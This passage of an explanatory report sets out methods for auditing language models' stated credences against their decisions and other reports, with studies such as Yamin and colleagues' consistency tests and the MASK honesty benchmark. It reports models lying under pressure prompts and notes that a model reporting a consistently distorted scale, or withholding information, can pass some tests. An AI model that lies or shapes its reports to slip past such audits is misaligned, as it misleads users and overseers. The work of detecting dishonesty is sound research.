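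Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. But the forecaster that Yuan and colleagues corrected, which used GPT-5.1 with a news search, had an average squared error of 0.047 on such pairs. That is equivalent to the sum missing 1 by about 22 percentage points, although a few large misses can account for most of such an average. The forecaster also gathered evidence separately for each question, so its credences may have differed between the two questions in a pair because it had read different articles.

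Training may improve coherence even when coherence isn't the objective. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced the coherence violations that Paleka and colleagues' checks detect.

### One model, two kinds of report

How an auditor obtains probabilities can change the result more than expected. Li and colleagues took 160 items, each with three mutually exclusive labels, and asked Qwen3.8-27B whether each label applied and whether it did not. They obtained probabilities both from the model's token probabilities for "yes" and "no" and from the numbers it wrote when asked for probabilities.

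| | Average distance of the total from 1 | Average total | Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.736 | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probabilities | 0.122 | 1.054 | 11.9% |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 19.0% |

Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities and written probabilities err in opposite directions, so at least one of them misrepresents any single set of credences the model might have. The token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. An auditor who combined a token probability for A with a written probability for "not A" could find a conflict where the credences had none, because the two numbers follow different reporting rules.

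Coherence on pairs also doesn't guarantee coherence on larger groups. Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, because it gave single labels slightly too much probability and the total includes the excess from all three.

### Averaging over what the model doesn't know

Another test uses the law of total probability, also called the law of iterated expectation. If *z* is something unknown with several possible values, then

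P(X) = Σ P(*z*) × P(X given *z*)

Yamin and colleagues tested the consistency of four language models' reported probabilities on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability of a condition, the probability of each possible value of some further fact about the patient, and the probability of the condition given each value. For comparison, they trained random forests, a standard statistical method, to predict the probabilities with and without the extra fact. The language models were typically much less consistent than the random forests, and no language model was reliably the best. Models that passed the tests comparing stated beliefs with decisions did not necessarily do well on this one. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent can truthfully report beliefs that break the rules of probability, so failing the test isn't evidence of lying.

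In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran a similar test on seven newer models, using invented cases. In one, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The probability that one of the sources is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure should therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

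GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the probabilities implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The medians were 0.3 and 0.5, so a minority of cases accounted for much of the average. When the prompt gave only verbal descriptions and the claim combined several parts, the average gap in log-odds ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Near a probability of one half, these gaps are about 4 and 19 percentage points.

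The two studies are hard to compare. Yamin and colleagues divided each gap by the model's probability, so a gap of 2 percentage points counts as 20 per cent when the probability is 0.10. Their models were also older and had to supply medical knowledge themselves, whereas Potash's prompts contained the evidence needed.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from incoherence that persists across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, while Gemini's persisted. Averaging answers over wordings would therefore help more with GLM. A fixed correction wouldn't help Gemini much, because the persistent errors differed in size and direction from case to case.

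### How much incoherence to allow

Given these results, an auditor shouldn't assume that any current model is exactly coherent. It is reasonable to start by assuming that the strongest models are coherent to within a few points when the prompt contains the evidence, but not when the reports are token probabilities or forecasts based on separate searches.

The auditor can keep the Boole–Fréchet bounds and let each one fail by up to *e*:

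max(0, *a* + *b* − 1 − *e*) ≤ credence in "A and B" ≤ min(1, min(*a*, *b*) + *e*)

For A between 0.6 and 0.8 and B between 0.7 and 0.9, this gives:

| Allowed violation *e* | Credence in "A and B" | Does the report of about 20 per cent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 to 0.80 | No |
| 0.02 | 0.28 to 0.82 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.85 | Only just |
| 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.10 to 1 | Yes |

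Coherence can still be useful with a generous allowance. In the bridge example, an *e* of 0.10 widens the range from 0.85–0.90 to 0.75–0.90, which is half as wide as the range for "likely" alone.

An average violation is too small to serve as *e*, because many individual cases exceed it. It can also mislead comparisons. In Li and colleagues' test, Jev's average violation was about half that of Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities, but Jev's violations exceeded 0.1 more often. A high percentile, such as the 95th, is safer. The auditor should measure it on the audited model, using the same kind of report and similar questions, including some about "A and B".

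These measurements come from reports, so they include rounding error as well as any incoherence in the credences. If the intervals for A and B already allow for rounding, adding the full measured violation counts the rounding twice and makes the bounds wider than necessary.

### Pooling answers from different runs

When a model's credences vary between runs, reports pooled from separate conversations describe a population of beliefs, and the auditor may not be able to tell which credences occur together in the same run.

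Chambers, Masatlioglu and Muniz-Langle (2026), in *Belief Identification in Populations*, study when an observer can recover the beliefs of a population of coherent agents from their credences in some events. One agent's credences in a suitable collection of events determine its full set of beliefs, but for a population, the distribution of credences in each event may not determine the distribution of whole beliefs. They show that whether it does depends on a graph that the observed events define on the possible states of the world. If the graph is nonseparable, meaning that it stays connected when any one point is removed, the observer can recover almost every distribution over a given number of agents. If it is separable, recovery almost always fails.

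Suppose a model's credence in A is 0.8 in half of its runs and 0.2 in the other half, and the same is true for B. If the runs with 0.8 for A are also the runs with 0.8 for B, the average credence in "A and B" is between 0.3 and 0.5. If they are instead the runs with 0.2 for B, the average is between 0 and 0.2. The separate records for A and B are identical in the two cases.

The problem disappears if every run has the same credences and only the reports vary. It also doesn't affect the average credence in A alone or in B alone, and the linear program remains valid for averages, because an average of coherent credences is coherent. Medians of coherent credences can be incoherent. For example, three runs might each assign 0.6 to one of three possible outcomes and 0.2 to each of the others, with a different outcome getting 0.6 each time. The median for every outcome is then 0.2, so the medians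 add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

Knowing which answers came from the same run matters when an auditor wants to find out how often a model believes two things at once, or whether a particular run was honest. The auditor can save the model's reasoning from one run, copy the conversation several times, and ask a different question in each copy. The answers share the same reasoning but can't influence one another. If the auditor records which run each answer came from, they can calculate the bounds for "A and B" for each run and then average them.

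## Adding the model's decisions

A model's choices can bound its credence even if it never reports one. Suppose a bet pays one unit if the bridge opens on schedule and nothing otherwise. An agent that values only its expected payoff would pay any price up to its credence, so at a credence of 0.75 it would pay up to 0.75 units. If it takes the bet at 0.70 and declines it at 0.80, its credence lies between those prices. Another report of "likely" would not narrow this range, but offering the bet at 0.75 would halve it.

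An auditor can keep only the credences that fit both the bets and the reports. If the model also reports 80 per cent, rounded to the nearest 10, its credence is between 0.75 and 0.85, and the bets narrow this range to 0.75–0.80. If it instead calls an on-time opening "unlikely", no credence fits both. This conflict may have the same causes as one between two reports, or the model's bets may depend on something besides the payoff.

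### From bets to other decisions

Few of a model's decisions are bets, but many have the same structure. Let *g* be what the model gains by acting if the statement is true, and *c* what it loses by acting if the statement is false, both compared with not acting. With a credence of *b*, it acts when

*b* × *g* > (1 − *b*) × *c*, which means *b* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

If a treatment harms a healthy patient nine times as much as it helps a sick one, the cut-off for recommending it is a credence of 0.9 that the patient is sick. An auditor who knows only that the ratio of harm to benefit is between 1 and 9 can place the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9. The auditor can then infer that the model's credence is at least 0.5 if it recommends the treatment and at most 0.9 if it withholds it.

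Stating the payoffs in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model applies them. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities carry a lot of information about their beliefs, but that the models may not act as those probabilities and the prompt's instructions imply. For each way of framing a decision, they estimated a cut-off, which is the belief at which the model acts half the time. An auditor could use a measured cut-off like this instead of one calculated from the payoffs, but would then also rely on Smolin and Wilder's assumption that stated probabilities are right on average.

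Attitudes to risk can also distort the bounds. A risk-averse model might decline a bet at 0.70 despite a credence of 0.75. The auditor can avoid this by having the model choose between winning a prize if the bridge opens on schedule and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If the model chooses the bridge when 70 balls are red and the urn when 80 are red, its credence is between 0.70 and 0.80, whatever its attitude to risk. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, counts this method, known as matching probabilities, among those that need no assumption about risk. But it still requires the prize to be worth the same to the model whether or not the bridge opens on schedule.

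### When the prize is worth more in one case

That requirement fails when preferences are *state-dependent*, meaning that the value of a payoff depends on whether the statement is true. Let *k* be the value of a unit of payoff if the bridge opens on time, divided by its value if it doesn't. The agent then bets according to

betting odds = credence odds × *k*

An agent with a credence of 0.75 and a *k* of 1 has the same betting odds, 3 to 1, as an agent with a credence of 0.60 (odds of 1.5 to 1) and a *k* of 2. The two agents accept and decline the same bets, so offering them more bets can't tell them apart. Tsakas shows more generally that for every credence strictly between 0 and 1, some state-dependent preferences would produce the same choices.

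A limit on *k* restores a bound. The prices of 0.70 and 0.80 correspond to betting odds of 2.33 and 4, and dividing by the possible values of *k* gives:

| Assumption about *k* | Credence allowed by the two bets |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Between 0.8 and 1.25 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | 0.54 to 0.89 |
| Any positive value | 0 to 1 |

The auditor can't tell from the bets alone which row to use. A *k* near 1 is often reasonable for a human bettor if the event has little to do with their life. It is harder to defend for a model whose training may have rewarded it for helping the bridge's builder.

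### A test for the direction of misreporting

Tsakas's method requires one extra choice and shows whether a reported probability is above or below the actual one. It isn't meant to recover the exact belief.

In the first step, the person reports a probability under a scoring rule that sets their chance of winning a fixed prize. The truthful report gives the best chance of winning if the person has no state-dependent preferences. If they have such preferences, the report follows the formula above, with the reported odds in place of the betting odds, so it is too high exactly when the prize is worth more to them if the event happens.

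The second step needs an *influential action*, something the experimenter can do that makes the event more likely. Suppose a Democrat has reported a probability that the Democratic candidate will win an election. The prize is $10,000, and the influential action is a $10,000 donation to the candidate's campaign. The experimenter offers two coin tosses:

- *The risky option* gives either both the prize and the donation, or neither.
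- *The hedging option* gives either the prize alone or the donation alone.

Both options make the donation half the time, so choosing between them doesn't change the candidate's chances. They differ only in whether the prize comes with the donation, which makes a Democratic victory more likely, or without it. Someone who values the prize more after a victory will choose the risky option, and their reported probability is too high. Someone who chooses the hedging option has reported a probability that is too low, and someone who is indifferent has reported an accurate one.

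If the report was 0.75 and the person chooses the risky option, the belief is below 0.75. This one-sided bound holds regardless of the size of *k* or how much the donation helps. It does require that the person has no separate opinion about the donation, such as an objection to money in politics. Tsakas also recommends paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, so that people don't adjust their report to hedge against the coin toss.

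*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) tries to identify the belief itself by adding a second event, called a proxy. It assumes that the person has no stake in the proxy once the original event is settled. The researcher chooses the proxy after seeing what the person might care about, so this assumption is easier to defend than the usual assumption that the person has no stake in the original event.

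Tsakas's test works on a language model only if the model values the prize and chooses its report to win it. If the model prints 95 out of habit, its choice between the coin tosses might reveal a preference about the bridge, but we couldn't use that choice to tell whether 95 is too high.

### Does the report guide the action?

It is hard to reward a model credibly, and hard to justify assuming that it has any particular preferences. For both reasons, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tests whether a rational agent who believed the model's reported probability could have acted as the model did. It doesn't infer a credence from the choices. The tests allow any preferences over combinations of actions and outcomes, including state-dependent ones, as well as risk aversion and some random variation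 in the choices.

The first condition is that, among cases with the same reported probability, the action should carry no further information about the outcome:

*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*

Here *a* is the action, *θ* the outcome and *p* the reported probability, and the formula means that *a* and *θ* are independent given *p*. Suppose a model reports a 60 per cent chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 have the disease, compared with 20 of the other 50, the model's decisions reflected something about the patients that its reports left out.

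The second condition is that choices should shift in step with the reported probability. With only two actions, the share of cases in which the model chooses a given one should always rise or always fall as the report rises. Yamin and colleagues' appendix extends this to any number of actions. Let *d*ₐ be how much better action *a* turns out if the patient is ill than if the patient is well, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model takes that action when it reports *p*. The average

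*m*(*p*) = Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) × *d*ₐ

must never fall as *p* rises. Suppose *d*ₐ is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling the disease out.

| Reported probability | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out | *m*(*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.8 |

This model passes. An auditor doesn't know the real values of *d*ₐ, so the test uses linear programming to look for values, not all equal, that would make the average rise. This makes the test lenient enough to pass even a model that ruled out the disease more often as its reported probability of disease rose, because the program could choose values under which the model prefers to call sick patients healthy.

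### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used the same four diagnosis tasks as in their iterated-expectation test. The structural heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, while the fever and infant crying cases came from probability models built by a paediatrics expert. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, for a total of 16 combinations of task and model setting. Each combination had 200 cases with five repetitions.

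The prompt described the patient in words, for example as a man aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on a heart trace. Yamin and colleagues asked the model for a probability in one conversation. In a separate one, they asked whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to, and they turned these last two answers into "yes", "no" or "defer". Because the conversations were separate, the stated probability could not influence the decision.

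They tested the first condition by estimating the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the outcome helps predict the action among cases with similar reports. This should be zero if the condition holds. The estimate was significantly above zero in all 16 combinations, so they rejected the condition in each one.

They also measured the size of the problem by training one statistical model to predict the action from the report, and another to predict it from the report and the outcome. The gain is the percentage by which adding the outcome reduces the log-loss, a standard measure of prediction error. The results in the table are averages over the four tasks.

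| Model setting | Average gain | Range over tasks | Average gain with patient details included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5.2% | 0.2% to 11.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.7% | 2.8% to 16.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.5% | −2.4% to 22.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.1% | 0.6% to 12.3% | 2.1% |

In the last column, both statistical models also had the patient's details as inputs. This allows for an AI model that is, say, more cautious with older patients whatever their chance of disease. The gains were usually smaller but remained significant in 12 of the 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the reports often contain nearly everything about the outcome that matters for the decision.

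The two measures sometimes disagree. For Llama on infant crying, the mutual information was 0.42, the highest value. With three possible actions, knowing the outcome should then reduce the log-loss by at least a quarter, but the predictive gain was only 0.6 per cent. This may be because each patient appears five times with the same outcome, which could create a false pattern for an estimator that compares similar cases. The predictive gains are therefore probably more reliable, and judging by them, the first condition seems to fail less universally than the count of 16 out of 16 implies.

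The second condition held much more often. It held strictly in 9 combinations, meaning that the average rose whenever the pattern of choices changed. It held only weakly in 6, and one combination clearly violated it. The earlier version of the paper compared two actions at a time and found significant violations between "yes" and "no" in only one combination, Llama on diabetes. Most of the other significant violations involved deferring, and GPT-5 with high reasoning had none.

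Yamin and colleagues also told the models how their probabilities would be scored. Under a penalty equal to the absolute error, an agent with a credence of 0.7 does best by reporting 1, because its expected penalty is then 0.30, compared with 0.42 for reporting 0.7. GPT-5 with high reasoning didn't exploit this. Its reports moved by about 0.06 on average, less than their typical variation of 0.09 when the same question was repeated. This is mild evidence that it reported honestly, but it also suggests that Tsakas's test, which needs a reporter that responds to the scoring rule, would not work on such a model.

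### What can pass both tests

Yamin and colleagues state that passing does not rule out deception. Their example is an agent that acts and reports numbers at random. It satisfies the first condition because its actions are unrelated to anything.

A more worrying case is a model that always reports the square of its credence, giving 0.36 for 0.60 and 0.81 for 0.90. Each report still corresponds to exactly one credence, so the action adds no information about the outcome beyond the report. The order of the reports is unchanged, so choices still shift in step with them. Any distortion that preserves order and gives each credence a different report passes both tests, so the tests can detect information that a model left out of its reports, but not a consistent distortion of the whole scale.

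More tests of the same kind wouldn't detect a shifted scale. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the data meet both conditions, some agent that really held the reported beliefs could have produced the same reports, actions and outcomes. An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside those data, such as known payoffs or bets against an urn.

### Honest rounding fails the first test

Suppose a model has a credence of 86 per cent in half of its cases and 94 per cent in the other half. It rounds to the nearest 10 per cent, so it always reports 90 per cent. It acts only when its credence is above 90 per cent, so it acts only in the second half. If its credences are *calibrated*, meaning that events to which it gives credence *b* happen a share *b* of the time, the outcome occurs in 94 per cent of the cases where it acts and 86 per cent of those where it doesn't. The action therefore predicts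 the outcome even though the model made every report in good faith.

In their appendix, Yamin and colleagues repeated the first test after recalibrating the reports with isotonic regression, which replaces each reported number with an estimate of how often the outcome occurs at that level. The condition still failed everywhere. The appendix doesn't deal with rounding, and recalibration can't undo it, because every case reported as 90 gets the same new value. Recalibration can also make the problem worse by merging neighbouring reports, which may be why the mutual information rose in 15 of the 16 combinations, for example from 0.08 to 0.33 for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease.

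The test can be repaired by allowing for the difference that rounding could cause. Let a report *r* cover a cell of credences of width *d*, here from 0.85 to 0.95. Assume that the credences are calibrated and that the action depends on the outcome only through the credence. Then

P(*θ* = 1 | *r*, *a*) = average credence among cases with report *r* and action *a*

Whatever the action, this average must lie inside the cell, so the averages for two actions can't be more than *d* apart:

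| P(*θ* = 1 | *r*, act) − P(*θ* = 1 | *r*, don't act) | ≤ *d*

In the example, the difference is 0.08 and the limit is 0.10, so rounding alone could explain the difference. It could not explain a difference of 0.25. The limit cannot be any lower, because the model's belief could be 0.95 in every case where it acts and 0.85 in every other case. If the model reports 95 by default for any belief from 0.70 to 1, the limit at that report rises to 0.30.

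Calibration is a strong assumption for models that are often overconfident. A weaker assumption is that outcomes never become less frequent as the credence rises. The auditor can then take the limit from the neighbouring reports. If the outcome occurs in 55 per cent of cases reported as 80 and 75 per cent of those reported as 100, its frequency for any credence reported as 90 must be between those figures, so rounding could explain a difference of up to 20 points.

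The repaired test needs a lot of data. With 40 cases per action and outcome rates near 0.8, the difference in rates has a standard error of about 0.09. To reject a limit of 0.10 at the 5 per cent level, the auditor would need to observe a difference of about 0.25.

The limit also applies to the predictive gains. By a standard inequality in information theory, if the outcome rates for different actions are within *d* of each other, knowing the outcome can remove at most a fraction *d* of the uncertainty about the action. The reduction is usually far smaller, and in the example it is 1.3 per cent. Six of the 16 gains that Yamin and colleagues report are above 10 per cent, so rounding calibrated credences to the nearest 10 can't explain them. The finer rounding common in models can explain even less.

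Noise might explain more. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the reports had an average standard deviation of about 0.10, the width of a ten-point cell. If the report varies randomly around a stable credence, cases with the same report have different credences, and the action can again show which are higher. The same happens if the credence changes between the conversation that produces the report and the one that produces the decision. An auditor can reduce the first problem by averaging the five reports for each patient, and could address the second by asking for the probability and the decision in separate copies of the same conversation, as when combining reports from one run.

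Rounding to a fixed grid keeps credences in order, so it doesn't normally cause a failure of the second test. Uneven rounding can cause one, because a report of 90 rounded to the nearest 10 could come from a higher credence than a report of 95 rounded to the nearest 5. Otherwise, good-faith reports that are coarse or noisy should tend to fail the first test and pass the second, which is roughly the pattern in the medical tasks. A model that deliberately withheld some information could produce the same pattern.

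### When brackets add nothing to observed choices

Decisions and reports can also be combined to predict what people would do in other circumstances. Economists call observed choices *revealed preferences* and answers about hypothetical choices *stated preferences*. Méango, Henry and Mourifié (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, use retirement as their main example. They study an average rate of choice rather than a belief, but the effect of coarse reports is still instructive.

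Suppose half of a group of workers are in poor health, and 60 per cent of those retire. A researcher wants to know what share of the whole group would retire if everyone were in poor health. The workers who are in poor health and retire make up 30 per cent of the group. If the healthy half were in poor health too, all of them might retire or none might, so the worst-case bounds are 30 and 80 per cent.

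Now suppose each worker had earlier stated the chance that they would retire if their health were poor. The researcher can compare healthy workers with those in poor health who gave the same answer. This comparison gives a single figure if workers who gave the same answer would behave alike, on average, in poor health. The stated chances needn't be accurate, as long as workers with different inclinations give different answers. This would help with language models, whose stated choice probabilities can differ markedly from their choices. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* suggests that models may be unable to articulate those probabilities, much as people can't state exactly how strong their preferences are.

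Coarse answers remove most of this benefit. Suppose the survey recorded only whether the stated chance was below 50 per cent:

| Stated chance | Share of workers in poor health | Share of these who retire | Share of healthy workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% or more | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The bounds are still 30 and 80 per cent. In the lower bracket, for instance, the workers who retire might all have stated a chance of exactly 40 per cent, while those who don't stated other figures. The healthy workers in that bracket might all have said 40 per cent, or none of them might have. Méango and colleagues prove that bracketed or rounded reports tighten the worst-case bounds only where everyone in a bracket who is actually in the relevant circumstances makes the same decision. This holds even when the researcher can link each person's report to their choice.

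Restricting the shape of the relationship makes the brackets useful again. If workers who state a higher chance are at least as likely to retire in poor health, the rate for any worker in the lower bracket can't exceed 80 per cent, the average in the upper one, and no rate in the upper bracket can be below 30 per cent, the average in the lower one. This narrows the bounds to 36–74 per cent. If workers who state a higher chance are also at least as likely to be in poor health, the upper bound falls to 55 per cent. The repaired rounding test uses neighbouring reports in the same way.

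Exact reports can help even when the researcher can't link them to individual choices. In a simulation by Méango and colleagues, data on choices alone bounded a retirement rate between 29 and 79 per cent. Adding exact reports from a separate survey, with gender recorded in both datasets, narrowed the range to 41–74 per cent. Further restrictions narrowed it to 64–72 per cent.

An auditor who can run the model can more easily learn what it would do in other circumstances by putting it in them, so the theorem matters mainly for logs of past use, where the auditor didn't control the circumstances. Rounded reports are still useful for bounding credences, since rounding to the nearest 10 leaves a range only 0.10 wide. But within that range, the model could act with any frequency from 0 to 1, unless the auditor assumes that the frequency rises with the credence.

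## Using bounds to audit honesty

Suppose a model tells a customer that a bridge is "very likely" to open on schedule, and an auditor wants to know whether the model believes it. The auditor needs a *second channel*, meaning evidence about the model's credence that doesn't depend on the statement being honest. The production interval of "very likely" isn't enough, because using it assumes that the statement is honest.

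The second channel might be a neutral question in a separate conversation, a decision that depends on the bridge, or a probe on the model's activations. Each replaces the assumption of good faith with a different one. A neutral question still relies on an honest answer, but it gives the model less reason to lie. A decision reveals a credence only if the auditor knows something about the model's goals. For a probe, the auditor needs error rates measured on cases where the model's belief is known, and Cooney and colleagues warn that lies in such cases may be easier to detect than the ones an auditor worries about.

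### Three verdicts

Let *S* be the set of credences at which the statement would be honest, and *C* the set that the second channel allows. The audit can return one of three verdicts:

- *Incompatible*: *S* and *C* have no credence in common.
- *Compatible*: every credence in *C* is also in *S*.
- *Unresolved*: *C* contains some credences in *S* and some outside it.

Suppose "very likely" covers credences from 0.80 to 0.95, and the model answers "75 per cent" to a neutral question about the bridge. If it rounds to the nearest 5 per cent, its credence is between 0.725 and 0.775, which is below the range for "very likely", so the verdict is incompatible. If it rounds to the nearest quarter, its credence is between 0.625 and 0.875, which overlaps that range, so the verdict is unresolved. Because the verdict depends on the rounding rule, the auditor should measure that rule before comparing the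 two reports.

A verdict that two reports are incompatible doesn't show which one is false. The model may have exaggerated to the customer, or it may have understated its confidence to the auditor. Both reports may also be honest, if the model had a credence of 0.85 in one conversation and 0.75 in the other. Asking the neutral question in a copy of the customer's conversation would rule out that explanation, but the copy would also preserve any incentive to lie. Yamin and colleagues compare decisions with reported probabilities, and this comparison may help show which report the model acts on.

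Incompatibility also does not show intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants the listener to accept as true. The comparison of *S* and *C* concerns only the first condition, and fine-tuning can distort a model's reports without giving it any aim to mislead.

A compatible verdict has a similar weakness. A model that gives the customer and the auditor the same false probability will pass.

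### How many statements are mismatched

For a set of statements, the auditor can bound the share that are seriously wrong. Let the *gap* be the distance from the model's credence to the nearest credence at which the statement would be honest. A model with a credence of 0.75 that says "very likely" has a gap of 0.05. Because the second channel gives only an interval, the auditor knows the smallest and largest possible gap for each statement. For any tolerance *t*,

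share with smallest gap > *t* ≤ share with gap > *t* ≤ share with largest gap > *t*

These bounds are sharp if the credences don't constrain one another, because they could then all be at the honest ends of their intervals or all at the dishonest ends.

Suppose a model calls 100 statements "very likely" and rounds its private answers to the nearest 5:

| Private answer | Statements | Credence allowed | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Verdict |
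|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 0.875–0.925 | 0 | 0 | Compatible |
| 80 | 15 | 0.775–0.825 | 0 | 0.025 | Unresolved |
| 75 | 15 | 0.725–0.775 | 0.025 | 0.075 | Incompatible |
| 50 | 10 | 0.475–0.525 | 0.275 | 0.325 | Incompatible |
| Refused | 10 | 0–1 | 0 | 0.80 | Unresolved |

With a tolerance of zero, between 25 and 50 per cent of the statements are mismatched. The lower figure includes only the incompatible statements, and the upper figure also includes the unresolved ones. The range is 10 to 35 per cent with a tolerance of 0.05 and 10 to 20 per cent with 0.10, where all the remaining uncertainty comes from the refusals.

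The auditor can therefore report that at least a quarter of the statements are mismatched, and that at most a fifth are off by more than 10 points. Many audits need only a one-sided bound like these two. The bounds can't give the exact share, and they miss small shadings. For example, if a model with a credence of 0.78 says "very likely" and privately answers "80 per cent", the verdict is "unresolved", however many statements it shades this way.

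### How MASK elicits beliefs

MASK, which Ren and colleagues built at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses neutral questions as its second channel. It has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable proposition such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that mention new evidence, since those might change the belief itself. The procedure has four steps:

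1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement.
2. Ask a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two related questions as well.
3. Have another language model match each reply to a version of the proposition, or to none.
4. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, record "no belief". If the reply under pressure takes no position, record an evasion. Otherwise, count a lie when the statement and the belief differ.

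Some examples skip the neutral questions because the prompt supplies the facts. These make up 27 per cent of the private test set, according to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard.

MASK compares a model's answers, not its credences. Three identical answers are compatible with the model having a probability as low as 0.29 of giving that answer each time, by the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval. Even if the model would always give the same answer, the best-guess rule implies only that its credence is above one half. So a model that is 55 per cent sure and one that is 99 per cent sure get the same label when they contradict themselves. MASK is therefore suitable for finding reversed answers but not exaggerated confidence.

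In the original tests, Grok 2 lied on 63.0 per cent of examples, GPT-4o on 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6 per cent. If an example counts as a lie when the model lies in at least one of ten runs of the same pressure prompt, the rates rise to 63.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 42.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a check, Ren and colleagues then removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its statements had been honest. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases they had classed as honest or lying.

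### Lying rates as ranges

Ren and colleagues count evasions and "no belief" examples as not lying. In a LessWrong post about *The MASK Benchmark*, they explain that a model that always evades should score zero for lies of commission. They add that their method counts lies of omission as evasions, although such omissions can mislead too.

An auditor can treat all of these examples as unknown instead. If *ℓ* is the share of lies and *h* the share of honest statements,

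*ℓ* ≤ lying rate ≤ 1 − *h*

The table applies this to the published rates. It also shows the rate after dropping the unclear examples, which assumes they resemble the clear ones.

| Model | Reported lying rate (%) | Unclear examples dropped (%) | Unclear examples kept as unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 81.6 | 63.0–85.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5 | 72.0 | 53.5–79.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 67.1 | 44.5–78.2 |
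| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 | 56.5 | 28.0–78.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 35.8 | 26.6–52.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 48.5 | 13.1–86.1 |

The upper ends are cautious because they count even plain refusals to take sides as possible lies. An auditor with the individual labels could exclude those refusals and count only replies that made a definite claim or hid something. The auditor should also exclude examples where the model has no belief about the proposition, since its reply then has no belief to contradict.

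Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest reported lying rate in the study, but 73 per cent of its examples were unclear, and its stated belief was correct in only 23 per cent. Its low rate probably reflects a lack of stable answers more than honesty. The same problem affects one of the paper's main findings, that models trained with more computation lie more. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so more of their examples can be counted as lies. When Ren and colleagues dropped the "no belief" examples, the relationship weakened, and in the ten-run version it disappeared.

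Grok 2's range lies above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so Grok 2 lied more often on these examples however one treats the unclear ones. DeepSeek-V3's range is also above Claude's, but by only 1.1 points, which sampling error could explain. GPT-4o's reported rate is 16 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B's, but their ranges overlap almost completely, so either model could have lied more often.

### Honesty scores since 2025

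Newer models lie much less often on MASK. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is about 96 per cent, which means a lying rate of about 4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95. But between 25 and 35 per cent of responses are evasive or show no belief, and Scale Labs acknowledges that this raises the scores of models whose beliefs are unclear. If we treat each of those responses as a possible lie, a reported lying rate of 4 per cent is only a lower bound, and the upper bound is between 29 and 39 per cent, depending on how many such responses there are.

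Differences among the best models are therefore hard to interpret. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These differences could easily disappear if unclear examples were as common as they are on the leaderboard. Honesty has also not improved steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows is false.

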